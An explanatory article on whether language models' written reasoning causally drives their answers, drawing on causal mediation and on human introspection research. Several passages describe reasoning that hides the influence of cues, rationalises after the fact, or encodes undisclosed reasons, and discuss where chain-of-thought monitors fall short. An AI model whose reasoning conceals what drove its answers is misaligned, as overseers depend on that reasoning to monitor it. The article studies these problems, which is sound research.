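# Whether language models' written reasoning is causally necessary for their answers

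## What it means for written reasoning to be causally necessary

Written reasoning, which researchers usually call chain of thought, is the text that a language model produces between reading a question and giving its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13, then adds the three sides and answers 30.

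People like written reasoning because it tends to improve a model's answers and looks like an explanation of them. Whether it really explains them is harder to establish, and depends largely on whether it helped cause them. Written reasoning is causally necessary for an answer if the model would never or rarely have given that answer without it. Testing this requires running the model again with the reasoning removed or changed, because even a convincing text can't show what the model would have answered without it.

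### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the network runs once from its first layer to its last, which is called a forward pass. The pass takes in all the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. The software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. To get a direct answer, meaning one with no written reasoning before it, an experimenter can write "The final answer is:" where the reasoning would have started and read off the probabilities for what comes next. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this method ("CoT" is short for chain of thought).

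A forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, because it has a fixed number of layers and information moves only upward through them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input lets the network process more positions in parallel but doesn't let it carry out more steps in sequence. It can do that only by writing a token and reading it back in. They trained small networks to multiply strings of elements from a group of 60 rotations, where each product depends on the one before. Without written reasoning, a network with two layers could keep track of about 8 elements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Beyond that limit, a network has to store its intermediate results in the text, because it has nowhere else to put them.

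Models once wrote out their reasoning mostly because users asked them to. Developers now train the most advanced models to "think out loud" before answering, in the words of the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how this training works for such models, called reasoning models. The model writes at length, gives an answer, and earns a reward if the answer is good. In the basic version of the method, nobody grades the reasoning itself. Training therefore favours text that helps the model reach a rewarded answer. This is a reason to expect the text to be useful, but it gives little reason to expect an accurate report of how the model reached its answer.

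The training also doesn't guarantee that the text matters every time. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model can do only by reasoning in writing from tasks on which it merely tends to reason in writing. A model that usually writes three paragraphs before answering may do so even when it could have answered immediately.

### Two routes to an answer

Information can get from the question to the answer in two ways.

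```
question ───> written reasoning ───> answer
    │                                  ^
    └──────────────────────────────────┘
```

A question can influence a model's answer through the written reasoning or directly, bypassing that text. Both routes are open because the forward pass that produces the answer takes in the question and the reasoning together, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to use only one of them. In the same pass, it can combine an intermediate result from the reasoning with a detail of the question that the reasoning never mentioned.

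Barez and colleagues cite a case in which a model seems to bypass its written reasoning. While working on a triangle problem, the model wrongly writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without ever flagging the mistake. The written steps don't lead to 13, so the number must have come from somewhere else.

The diagram is simplified, but two routes are enough for most of the experiments. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses separate nodes for the instruction, a reasoning model's long thinking passage, the chain of thought and the answer, and each extra node adds more possible routes.

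### Three questions that people run together

One can ask whether the answer depends on there being some written text, whether it depends on the particular content of that text, and whether the text shows what influenced the answer. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

In an invented example, a question lists forty numbers and asks whether any three of them add up to zero. A model that has to answer directly is right half the time, no better than chance. With written reasoning, it is right 90% of the time. An experimenter then replaces the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length, and accuracy stays the same. The model needs the extra text but not its content, because the dots also give the network extra positions at which to check many triples in parallel. The experimenter then adds a line to the question in which a professor guesses "yes". The model answers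 "yes" more often, but its reasoning still lists triples and never mentions the professor. The reasoning fails to disclose an influence on the answer, and this would be true even if the dots had not helped.

Real models rarely benefit from dots as this one does. They need special training to do so, and He and colleagues argue that dots can help only on problems that split into parallel parts, since they add width but no depth. Still, this possibility is why Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, treat gains from extra computation, which come from the text's length, as a separate worry from post-hoc rationalisation, in which the text justifies an answer that was already fixed and has no effect on it.

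Higher scores don't show that a model's answers depend on its written reasoning, either. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) argues that a model may do better when it writes out its reasoning even if the computation behind its answers happens elsewhere, and it reports cases where plausible reasoning had close to no measured influence on the answer. The average score over a thousand questions can also rise when the reasoning had no effect on most of them.

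Content dependence, meaning that the answer depends on what the reasoning says, can also be shallow. Finished reasoning usually states the answer near the end, so the model only has to copy it. Changing that line will change the answer, but this is weak evidence about whether the earlier steps led to the line.

Disclosure is part of what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Under Barez and colleagues' strict definition, faithful reasoning must be sound, causally relevant (changing a stated reason would change the conclusion), and complete (it discloses all the relevant causes, though not every internal computation).

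### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians can measure how much of an influence travels along each route. Let *q* be a multiple-choice question and *q′* the same question with a hint added, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". Let *r* be the reasoning the model writes after *q*, and *r′* what it writes after *q′*. Let *p(q, r)* be the probability that the model answers B after reading *q* followed by *r*. An experimenter can paste either reasoning after either question, so there are four such probabilities. Here are some invented values.

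| | Reasoning *r* (written without the hint) | Reasoning *r′* (written with the hint) |
|---|---|---|
| Question *q* (no hint) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Question *q′* (hint) | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The total effect is the whole change that the hint brings about:

*p(q′, r′) − p(q, r)* = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

The direct effect is what remains when the hint appears but the reasoning stays as it was:

*p(q′, r) − p(q, r)* = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

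The indirect effect leaves the hint out and brings in only the reasoning that the hint produced:

*p(q, r′) − p(q, r)* = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.50, but the total effect is 0.60. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, shows that the parts need not sum to the whole unless the system is linear. In the table, the hint and the hinted reasoning have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and the missing 0.10 is their joint contribution. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) gives two ways to assign it. One keeps the direct effect at 0.20 and raises the indirect effect to 0.40, while the other keeps the indirect effect at 0.30 and raises the direct effect to 0.30. The text therefore carries either two thirds or half of the hint's influence, depending on the convention,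 and such a percentage means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

In an extreme version of Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, giving it without the drug also has no effect, so the indirect effect is zero too. Yet the drug cures the patient, because the patient takes aspirin with it. A hint could behave the same way if it matters only once the reasoning has narrowed the options to two.

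The definitions come from medicine. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the direct effect in this form to Robins and Greenland in 1992, who asked questions such as how much of the benefit of quitting smoking does not come from its effect on blood pressure. As Pearl explains, measuring it properly would mean testing the same person twice, with and without the treatment, which is rarely possible. An experimenter can easily run a language model twice, restoring the original text before the second run.

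Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the direct effect of hints from a "Stanford professor" and their indirect effect through the written reasoning, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. In all three of the small models they tested first, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero on every set and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect dominated on two of the sets in Gemma 3 4B, and the indirect effect did in Llama 3 8B. They had selected reasoning that didn't mention the hint, but the automated judge they used was poor at spotting mentions. That weakens the claim that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without mentioning it, but not the finding that both effects operate at once.

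A large direct effect doesn't show that the written reasoning was unnecessary. To diagnose a patient, a model might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age straight from the question. Age would then have a direct effect on the diagnosis, even though the model couldn't make the diagnosis without the written steps.

### Backup causes

Written reasoning is causally necessary for an answer if the answer would have been different without it. Lawyers call this a but-for test, and philosophers have long known that it misses some causes. One such case is overdetermination, where each of several causes is enough to produce the effect. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Jane and Julie both poison Bob. If either dose was enough to kill him, he would have died without Jane's and he would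 have died without Julie's, so neither passes the test. Another case is preemption, where one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it otherwise. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) describes a toy network in which a "general" neuron makes a "private" neuron fire. If the general is silenced, a "major" neuron makes the private fire instead, so the general fails the test even though it caused the firing.

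Removing a model's written reasoning shows whether the model could have answered without it, which is often what we want to know, but not whether the model used the reasoning when it was there. Suppose a model writes out 17 × 3 = 51 and answers 51. If we remove the reasoning, it still answers 51, because it can do the multiplication in a single pass. The reasoning was therefore not necessary, but in the original run the model may well have copied the 51 from its own text instead of computing it directly.

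The same thing happens inside the network. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), redundancy is very common in neural networks, and experiments that switch off one component at a time probably miss many of the causes. To deal with preemption, the paper describes disabling the component already found and seeing what takes over. A rough equivalent for text is to leave some reasoning in place but change it to point to a different answer. If the answer follows the altered reasoning, the text has an influence that simply removing it would have hidden. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret.

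Some tasks may be impossible for a model to solve without written reasoning. He et al. argue from circuit theory that on long strings of the 60 rotations, no network can do better than guessing in a single pass, however it was trained. Their small networks got every string right with written reasoning, but only about one in sixty when filler replaced it. No such limit is known for most questions people ask models, so researchers rely on measurement. Bürger et al. count reasoning as necessary for an answer when the probability of that answer without it is below 0.01.

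### Why the results are about rates

Because the software samples tokens at random, a model can give different answers to the same question. If it answers B with its reasoning and C without it, that one pair of runs is weak evidence that the reasoning changed the answer, since the model might also have answered C on another run with the reasoning.

Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) does this when it deletes one step of a model's reasoning and has the model write a later step again, so sampling noise can't explain any difference. Bürger and colleagues doubt that this is enough when a whole chain of reasoning follows the change. A trivial edit to the question can change one early word, after which the two texts diverge and may end in different answers, even though the edited detail had no real bearing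 on the problem. They also argue against labelling single responses by comparing each with a second run. Two runs can produce identical reasoning, then differ from each other when each is repeated with the same random seed but without the detail. The comparison would label one response as influenced by the detail and the other as not, although the two are word for word the same. Rewriting a single step, with everything before it fixed apart from the deletion, leaves the texts much less room to diverge, so the objection is weaker there. But the result still shows a dependence under only one rule for picking tokens, and doesn't measure how strong the dependence usually is.

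Repeated runs do support a minimum estimate of how many answers the hint influenced. In the table above, the model answers B 70 per cent of the time with the hint and 10 per cent without. If the hint doesn't make the model more likely to reach B for unrelated reasons, then at least 0.60 out of every 0.70, or about 86 per cent, of the B answers given with the hint were caused at least partly by it, though nobody can say which ones. The true share may be higher, because the model may have used the hint for some answers that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that relies on a laboratory value for every correct diagnosis but could replace it with other evidence half the time. The calculation gives 50 per cent, although the true share is 100 per cent.

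### What the causal chain leaves open

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in the post *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* that a causal chain from question to reasoning to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning to be faithful. On this view, an experiment showing that the answer depended on the text alone, with no direct path from the question, would not establish that the reasoning was faithful.

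Written reasoning can accurately describe how a model reached its answer without being causally necessary for that answer. If a question is easy, the network may settle the answer in a single pass, and the text may describe that process correctly even though deleting it would change nothing. So when removing the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the reasoning could be either an accurate account or a post-hoc rationalisation. Causal necessity doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the answer may depend on the text in a way that readers can't see. For example, a model could write an argument that appears to support A for one reason while the wording encodes a different reason that determines the answer.

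The post also questions whether anyone should want the answer to depend on the text alone. Suppose someone asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, and a machine takes over your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control to you for the last word. If you say "French", you contradict the reasoning you just spoke, and an experimenter who wants the answer to follow from the reasoning calls you unfaithful. Barez and colleagues would count a stated reason as irrelevant if its opposite led to the same answer. On easy questions, that standard seems to penalise a model for answering correctly. It is much more reasonable when the model has no other way of finding the answer. And a model that ignores a falsehood planted by an experimenter might still have used its own, true version of the statement.

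In a later comment, nostalgebraist concedes that the diagram is ambiguous. If "reasoning" means the literal string of tokens, the order of writing determines most of the arrows, since later text can't affect earlier text, and the only thing left to test is whether the question also affects the answer directly. If "reasoning" means the considerations that the text presents, an answer already present in the network could influence which considerations get written down, and the literal diagram would not show it. Nostalgebraist points out that people argue like this all the time. They decide to defend a claim, look for a good argument, and present the argument without mentioning the decision.

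## Whether people's reports of their thinking can be trusted

When people explain why they did something, the reason they give may have played no part in it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that even their correct explanations don't come from introspection.

### Stockings and detergent

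In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone said no, and many looked worried by the question. The researchers found this effect by accident while testing whether the smell of the garments would sway people, which it didn't.

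In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. Some pairs were chosen to make a particular answer more likely. "Ocean–moon", for example, was meant to prompt "Tide" when students had to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word, on average from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but hardly anyone mentioned them when explaining an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

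When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number the pair had actually influenced. They estimated the second number by subtracting the number of students who gave the target word without seeing the pair from the number who gave it after seeing the pair. The ratios of reported to estimated influence ranged from 0 to 244%.

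The high ratios are weaker evidence than they look because, as with hints to a model, this subtraction gives only the minimum number of students influenced. If 20 students in 100 say "Tide" with the pair and 10 in 100 say it without, the estimate is 10, but "ocean" may have led all 20 to that answer. All 20 could then truthfully report an influence, and the ratio would be 200%. A ratio of zero is harder to explain away, because the pair presumably influenced some students and none of them reported it.

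The students' own reasons weren't necessarily false, either. Half of those who said "Tide" would probably have said it anyway, perhaps because their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the influences they introduced may often have been only one cause among several, and that people may have been right to think another cause mattered more. This is a weak defense of the people who chose stockings, since the stockings didn't differ in quality.

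### What outsiders would guess

Mistakes like these don't by themselves show where people's explanations come from. Nisbett and Wilson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are often wrong about what influenced them, even when they remember both the influence and their response to it.
2. Outsiders who have only read a description of the situation make the same mistakes.
3. If outsiders give the same answers and are right just as often, there's no need to suppose that the people involved are drawing on private knowledge.
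4. So both groups are probably relying on the same common-sense theories about what causes what. Sometimes the theory fits the case and the explanation is correct, but that isn't introspection.

On this view, someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people may just have asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that none of their enemies were there.

The first premise includes the word "often", but the studies don't show how often people are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected errors. They acknowledge this, and add that they were no better than their subjects at predicting which influences would matter. They also accept that their studies don't rule out accurate reports, for instance from people interrupted in the middle of a thought.

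The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Nisbett and Bellows tested directly in an experiment the paper describes. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then rated how much each of the five had influenced each judgment. Because different readers saw different versions of the file, the experimenters could work out the true average effects.

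Observers never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect how much they liked that person. The table shows correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
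| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |

For intelligence, the observers' guesses correlated at .98 with the true effects, and the readers' guesses at .94. For the other three judgments, the observers were about as inaccurate as the readers.

A tie between readers and observers means something different when both are inaccurate than when both are accurate. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports were close to useless, so any private access they had to what influenced them didn't help. On intelligence, the observers did so well that the readers had almost no room to do better. The readers might have found the right answer by introspection while the observers reached it from common knowledge, but the result would look the same if the readers had no private access. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is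 more accurate than an observer's guess. That is a sensible requirement for crediting anyone with introspection, but failing to meet it doesn't prove that there was none. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects on similar grounds that inferring a lack of access from the similarity between subjects and observers confounds the test.

The experiment is also cruder than its correlations suggest. Each correlation compares averages for only five factors, so the gap between .94 and .98 means very little. And averaging across people would hide whether each person knew what had influenced them. If one reader couldn't forgive the spilled coffee, another found it endearing, and both knew how they had reacted, the two would cancel out in the averages.

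### Reporting thoughts and explaining them

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted most of these findings but attributed them to the questions participants were asked. In their account, people can directly report only what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to or have just attended to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can report the 315 they got from 7 × 45, and perhaps the 3 they carried, but not how they remembered that 7 × 5 is 35. Recognising a face or carrying out a well-practised skill leaves little or nothing to report.

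Ericsson and Simon divide verbal reports into three levels. At Level 1, people say aloud thoughts that are already in words, which shouldn't affect their thinking at all. At Level 2, they put into words something that isn't already verbal, such as a mental picture. This may slow them down but shouldn't change the steps they take. Level 3 covers everything that needs further mental work, such as watching for one kind of thought or giving reasons. Examples are a driver announcing every hazard and a player justifying each move in a game. Ericsson and Simon expected Level 3 reports to change how people think, because people have to produce information they wouldn't otherwise have attended to.

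Two of the experiments they review show the difference. In a 1973 study by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature of a pair of letters was the correct one, and 20 others did the same problems in silence. The two groups solved about the same number, but thinking aloud took about 50% longer. In 1962, Gagné and Smith had people state a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs are moved between pegs. These people later did much better on a harder version than people who had not given reasons. A follow-up by Wilder and Harvey found that giving the reasons silently helped just as much during practice, so the benefit apparently came from having to find reasons rather than from speaking them.

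Ericsson and Simon say that researchers in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed mostly asked the wrong questions. Some questions, such as why a person had accepted more electric shock than average, were easy to answer with a plausible guess, and guessing may well take less effort than searching one's memory. In many cases, too much time had passed for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory. Other questions were about something that had never been in memory. For example, when experimenters compare two groups, participants can't remember why they behaved differently from the other group, because the participants never made that comparison.

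Ericsson and Simon also reexamine a 1931 experiment in which Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. The person typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. But Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, and that those who left it out had reached the solution all at once. This fits the idea that people could report the hint when they had attended to it. It isn't conclusive, since Maier also found that people who saw a useless hint before the useful one credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

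Ericsson and Simon's reply supports treating verbal reports as a partial record of what people attend to, but not as a complete list of causes. If the position of the stockings influenced people without catching their attention, thinking aloud wouldn't have revealed that influence, however carefully the interviewers had phrased their instructions. More generally, Ericsson and Simon hold that missing information doesn't invalidate what a report contains, but that leaving something out doesn't show it had no influence.

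A match between people's words and their behaviour also doesn't establish that the words, or the thoughts they express, caused the behaviour. In a card-sorting experiment they cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. That is strong evidence against the claim that people say one thing and do another, but their words would match their actions just as well if they had already chosen a pile in some other way.

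### Whether thinking aloud changes the thinking

If speaking changes how people think, even an accurate report describes only how they think while speaking. Psychologists call such a change reactivity. They usually test for it by comparing people who think aloud with people who do the same task in silence.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, did this with four tasks and 24 paid students. The students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, solved five-letter anagrams, did visual pattern puzzles known as Raven's matrices, and picked the gamble with the higher expected payoff from each of several pairs. In a typical pair, one gamble offered a 32% chance of $6.90 and the other a 54% chance of $4.30, so the expected payoffs were about $2.21 and $2.32.

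Based on Ericsson and Simon's theory, Russo and colleagues expected thinking aloud to leave accuracy unchanged on the anagrams and gambles. They thought it might interfere with addition, which puts a heavy load on short-term memory, and with the pattern puzzles, which require people to turn pictures into words. Thinking aloud did reduce accuracy on addition by 14 percentage points, but it also raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 points, which the theory did not predict. It had no significant effect on accuracy on the pattern puzzles. It slowed people down on all four tasks, most of all on the anagrams, which took 44% longer.

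The researchers suggest that students may have taken more care over the gambles because someone was listening, but they call this speculation. Only six students did each task in each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. Whatever the exact figures, the researchers advise experimenters to include a silent group as a check, because theory can't yet reliably predict which tasks are safe.

Russo and colleagues also had students solve problems silently and report their thoughts immediately afterwards. Students who could see only their own answer made between 25% and 74% fewer statements than when they thought aloud, depending on the task. Students who could see the original addition problem made more statements than when they thought aloud, an average of 13.3 compared with 10.1. The researchers suspect that people who could see a problem again were partly reconstructing how they must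 have solved it. Even after a delay of only a few seconds, people seem able to invent the kind of plausible account Nisbett and Wilson described.

A much larger body of evidence supports Ericsson and Simon on the main point. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, combined 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. The average effect of thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero (r = −.03), even after they accounted for whether the task was visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Every kind of verbal report tended to slow people down.

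Thinking aloud can hurt performance on some tasks even if its average effect is zero. Russo and colleagues found gains on gambles and losses on addition, which would largely cancel out in an average. The effect can also depend on who is thinking aloud. *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010) reported that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's matrices. Two people can also get the same score in different ways, so equal accuracy is only indirect evidence that they thought alike.

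If people perform about as well in silence as when they think aloud, speaking is usually not causally necessary for their answers. Their answers may still depend on silent inner speech. Comparing people who talk with people who keep quiet can't show whether they do, because both groups may be using inner speech.

People's spoken reasoning can be informative even when it isn't necessary for their choices. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* pairs 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud with the risky choices they made. Language models that read the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. Unlike the reports of Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, the transcripts evidently contained information that an outsider couldn't have guessed. But someone who has already made up their mind will tend to talk in favour of their choice,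 so successful prediction doesn't show that the spoken reasons produced the choice.

### The same comparison in language models

A language model writes its reasoning before its answer, so in timing the reasoning resembles thinking aloud more than the explanations Nisbett and Wilson collected. The resemblance may not go much further. Ericsson and Simon had a theory of why people who think aloud report what they are attending to, but there is no equally well-tested theory for models. The observer comparison can be used without such a theory, because it tests only whether a model's account of itself is more accurate than what an outsider could work out.

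Binder and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned models (trained them further) to predict their own responses to a prompt without first producing them. Each model predicted its own outputs better than other models could. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, that counts as privileged knowledge.

This knowledge is limited, though. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that a model could pass by silently working out its response and then reporting the property it was asked about, a possibility that Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, you can probably predict what you would order in a familiar restaurant better than a stranger could by imagining yourself there, but that doesn't mean you know why you would order it.

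Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could describe the reasons for their choices. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision, between two options that differed in five attributes. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between two condos, which differed in attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so a character might strongly prefer low ceilings. They then fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training data did not include the weights.

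The models learned the preferences well. The weights that the researchers inferred from the models' new choices correlated at .84 and .87 with the weights they had set. The researchers then asked each model, in a separate conversation that showed none of its choices, how heavily it weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights the models actually used. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the rest, these correlations rose to .74 and .75. The models also became better at reporting preferences they had before any of this training.

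Nisbett and Wilson would have asked whether an outsider could have given the same answers. They discuss studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists had some idea of how they weighted different pieces of information, and argue that the researchers should also have asked what weights an average colleague would use. If those answers were just as accurate, the experts might only have been repeating what their profession had taught them. Plunkett and colleagues used the original models, without the fine-tuning, in place of the average colleague. Their answers had correlations of only .10 and −.01 with the weights that the fine-tuned models used, so common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the result.

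But the original models had never seen the characters' choices. A tougher comparison would show another model all 50 of a character's choices and ask it to estimate the weights, which it might do very well, since the weights determined every choice. The original models could also have reached the right answer with less introspection. During training, a model could have learned that Macbeth likes low ceilings, much as it might learn a fact about a character in a novel, and then used that fact both to choose for him and to describe him. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected, but they did show that a model's description of its preferences can be substantially accurate without any of its choices in view.

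### Training reasoning to be predictive

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply the observer comparison to written reasoning and use it to train models. They take a question with two possible answers and add a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. The model reasons and answers. A second language model, the simulator, reads this and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the reasoning shows that the professor's opinion determined the answer, the simulator should predict the other answer.

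Another simulator, which plays the role of Nisbett and Wilson's observer, makes the same prediction from the question and answer alone. If both simulators do equally well, the reader has learned nothing new from the reasoning. If the one that sees the reasoning does worse, the reasoning has misled it.

When the reasoning leads the simulator to the wrong prediction, the original model rewrites it to say plainly that the cue influenced the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading originals less likely. The process doesn't discourage the model from deferring to professors, as long as it says so.

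On these questions, training improved the simulator's score by about 35 points out of 100. The score combines the simulator's accuracy on answers that the cue changed with its accuracy on answers that the cue didn't change. A simulator that always said the cue had changed the answer would score zero, so a model can't do well just by always reporting that the cue influenced it. The researchers also tested ordinary variations on questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. They kept only variations on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed just by answering the question itself. This avoids much of the problem of a tie at high accuracy. On these variations, the improvement was only 2 points.

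The gap between 35 and 2 is a reason for caution. A professor's opinion is a conspicuous influence with a simple effect, and a model can learn a sentence that acknowledges it. Describing how one would handle a related question takes a more general account of one's own reasoning, and training improved that very little. The gains also did not carry over to cues against an answer rather than for one. If training had given the models better access to what influenced them, one might expect it to have helped with both kinds of cue. They seem instead to have learned to recognise and report a particular kind of influence, although a model could have general access and still have learned only a narrow habit of reporting.

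Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of people's correct reports could apply here too. A model might learn that it tends to follow a professor when a question is hard, and write that it did so whenever a professor is mentioned and the question is hard. It would usually be right, and the simulator would do well, but the model would be applying a theory about itself. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a related worry about a method in which one copy of a model describes internal activity in English and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. They argue that successful reconstruction shows that the description contained enough information to identify the activity, but not that it correctly described what the activity does.

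Hase and Potts set a more useful test than this, because their simulator has to predict what the model would do in a different situation. A safety monitor could use an accurate prediction even if it came from a learned theory. But a theory learned from past cases will tend to fail on influences missing from those cases, which are the ones a monitor would most need to detect.

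## The silent dog method: three controls on thinking aloud

In *The Case of the Silent Dog*, a review of a book by Ericsson and Simon, the psychologist Steven Hayes (1986) suggested a way to test whether inner speech guides people who work in silence. Experimenters still compare thinking aloud with silence, but they also interrupt people's self-talk to see whether performance changes, and they give newcomers a record of what earlier participants said to see whether it changes what the newcomers do. Hayes, White and Bissett (1998) restated the idea in *Protocol analysis and the "silent dog" method* and argued that some combinations of results show unambiguously whether people's own words govern their behaviour.

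The name comes from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night and the dog on guard doesn't bark. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor, because it would have barked at a stranger. In Hayes's method, the silence is that performance doesn't change when people start thinking aloud, which suggests that they were already saying much the same thing to themselves. If the results don't fit the expected pattern, the dog has "barked", as Cabello and O'Hora (2002) put it in *Addressing the Limitations of Protocol Analysis*, and the experimenter can infer nothing from the recorded talk.

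### What behaviour analysts want to know

Hayes is a behaviour analyst. Behaviour analysis, the school of psychology that B. F. Skinner founded, explains what people and animals do mainly by the consequences of their past actions. A pigeon that gets grain after every eighth peck will learn to peck quickly without any words for what it is doing. People in similar experiments often behave differently. Cabello and O'Hora describe a 1978 study by Lowe, Harzem and Hughes in which adults could earn points for a response only after a fixed interval. Those who counted during the intervals responded in a very different pattern from those who didn't, who responded much as animals do.

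Results like these led behaviour analysts to ask when people are following a rule they have stated to themselves, such as "count to thirty, then press", and when consequences alone have shaped what they do. Ericsson and Simon wanted to reconstruct the thought process, so for them a report is useful only if its content matches that process. Behaviour analysts need to know only whether the spoken rule does the same job as the silent one. Cabello Luque and O'Hora (2016), in *Verbal Reports in the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, call this functional equivalence and stress that the two rules needn't have the same content, since someone might count silently in Spanish and aloud in English. They prefer to ask about function because an experimenter can answer that question by observing behaviour, whereas nobody can inspect a private thought to see whether a report matches it.

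The behaviour analyst's question resembles asking whether a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Answering either question would not show whether the words are accurate.

### The controls

Suppose someone earns a point by pressing a key exactly eight times, and counts to eight out loud when an experimenter asks them to think aloud. The counting matches the pressing but may not guide it. The person may be pressing by feel and counting along as commentary, or they might never have thought of counting if the experimenter hadn't asked them to talk.

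Comparing this person with people who work silently tests whether being asked to talk changed how the person did the task. If it led them to count, and counting helps, people who think aloud should do better than people who don't. If the two groups do equally well, the request probably made little difference. But this test doesn't detect irrelevant talk, because someone who presses by feel might do just as well while describing their holiday plans.

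Experimenters use masking to check whether words matter to the task at all. People recite something unrelated, such as the alphabet, so that they can't talk to themselves about the task. Someone who presses by feel should still press correctly, while someone who relies on counting should lose their place. Masking can't show which words people rely on, though, because someone who keeps time by silently repeating a rhyme with eight beats would also lose their place, even if they had never mentioned the rhyme when thinking aloud.

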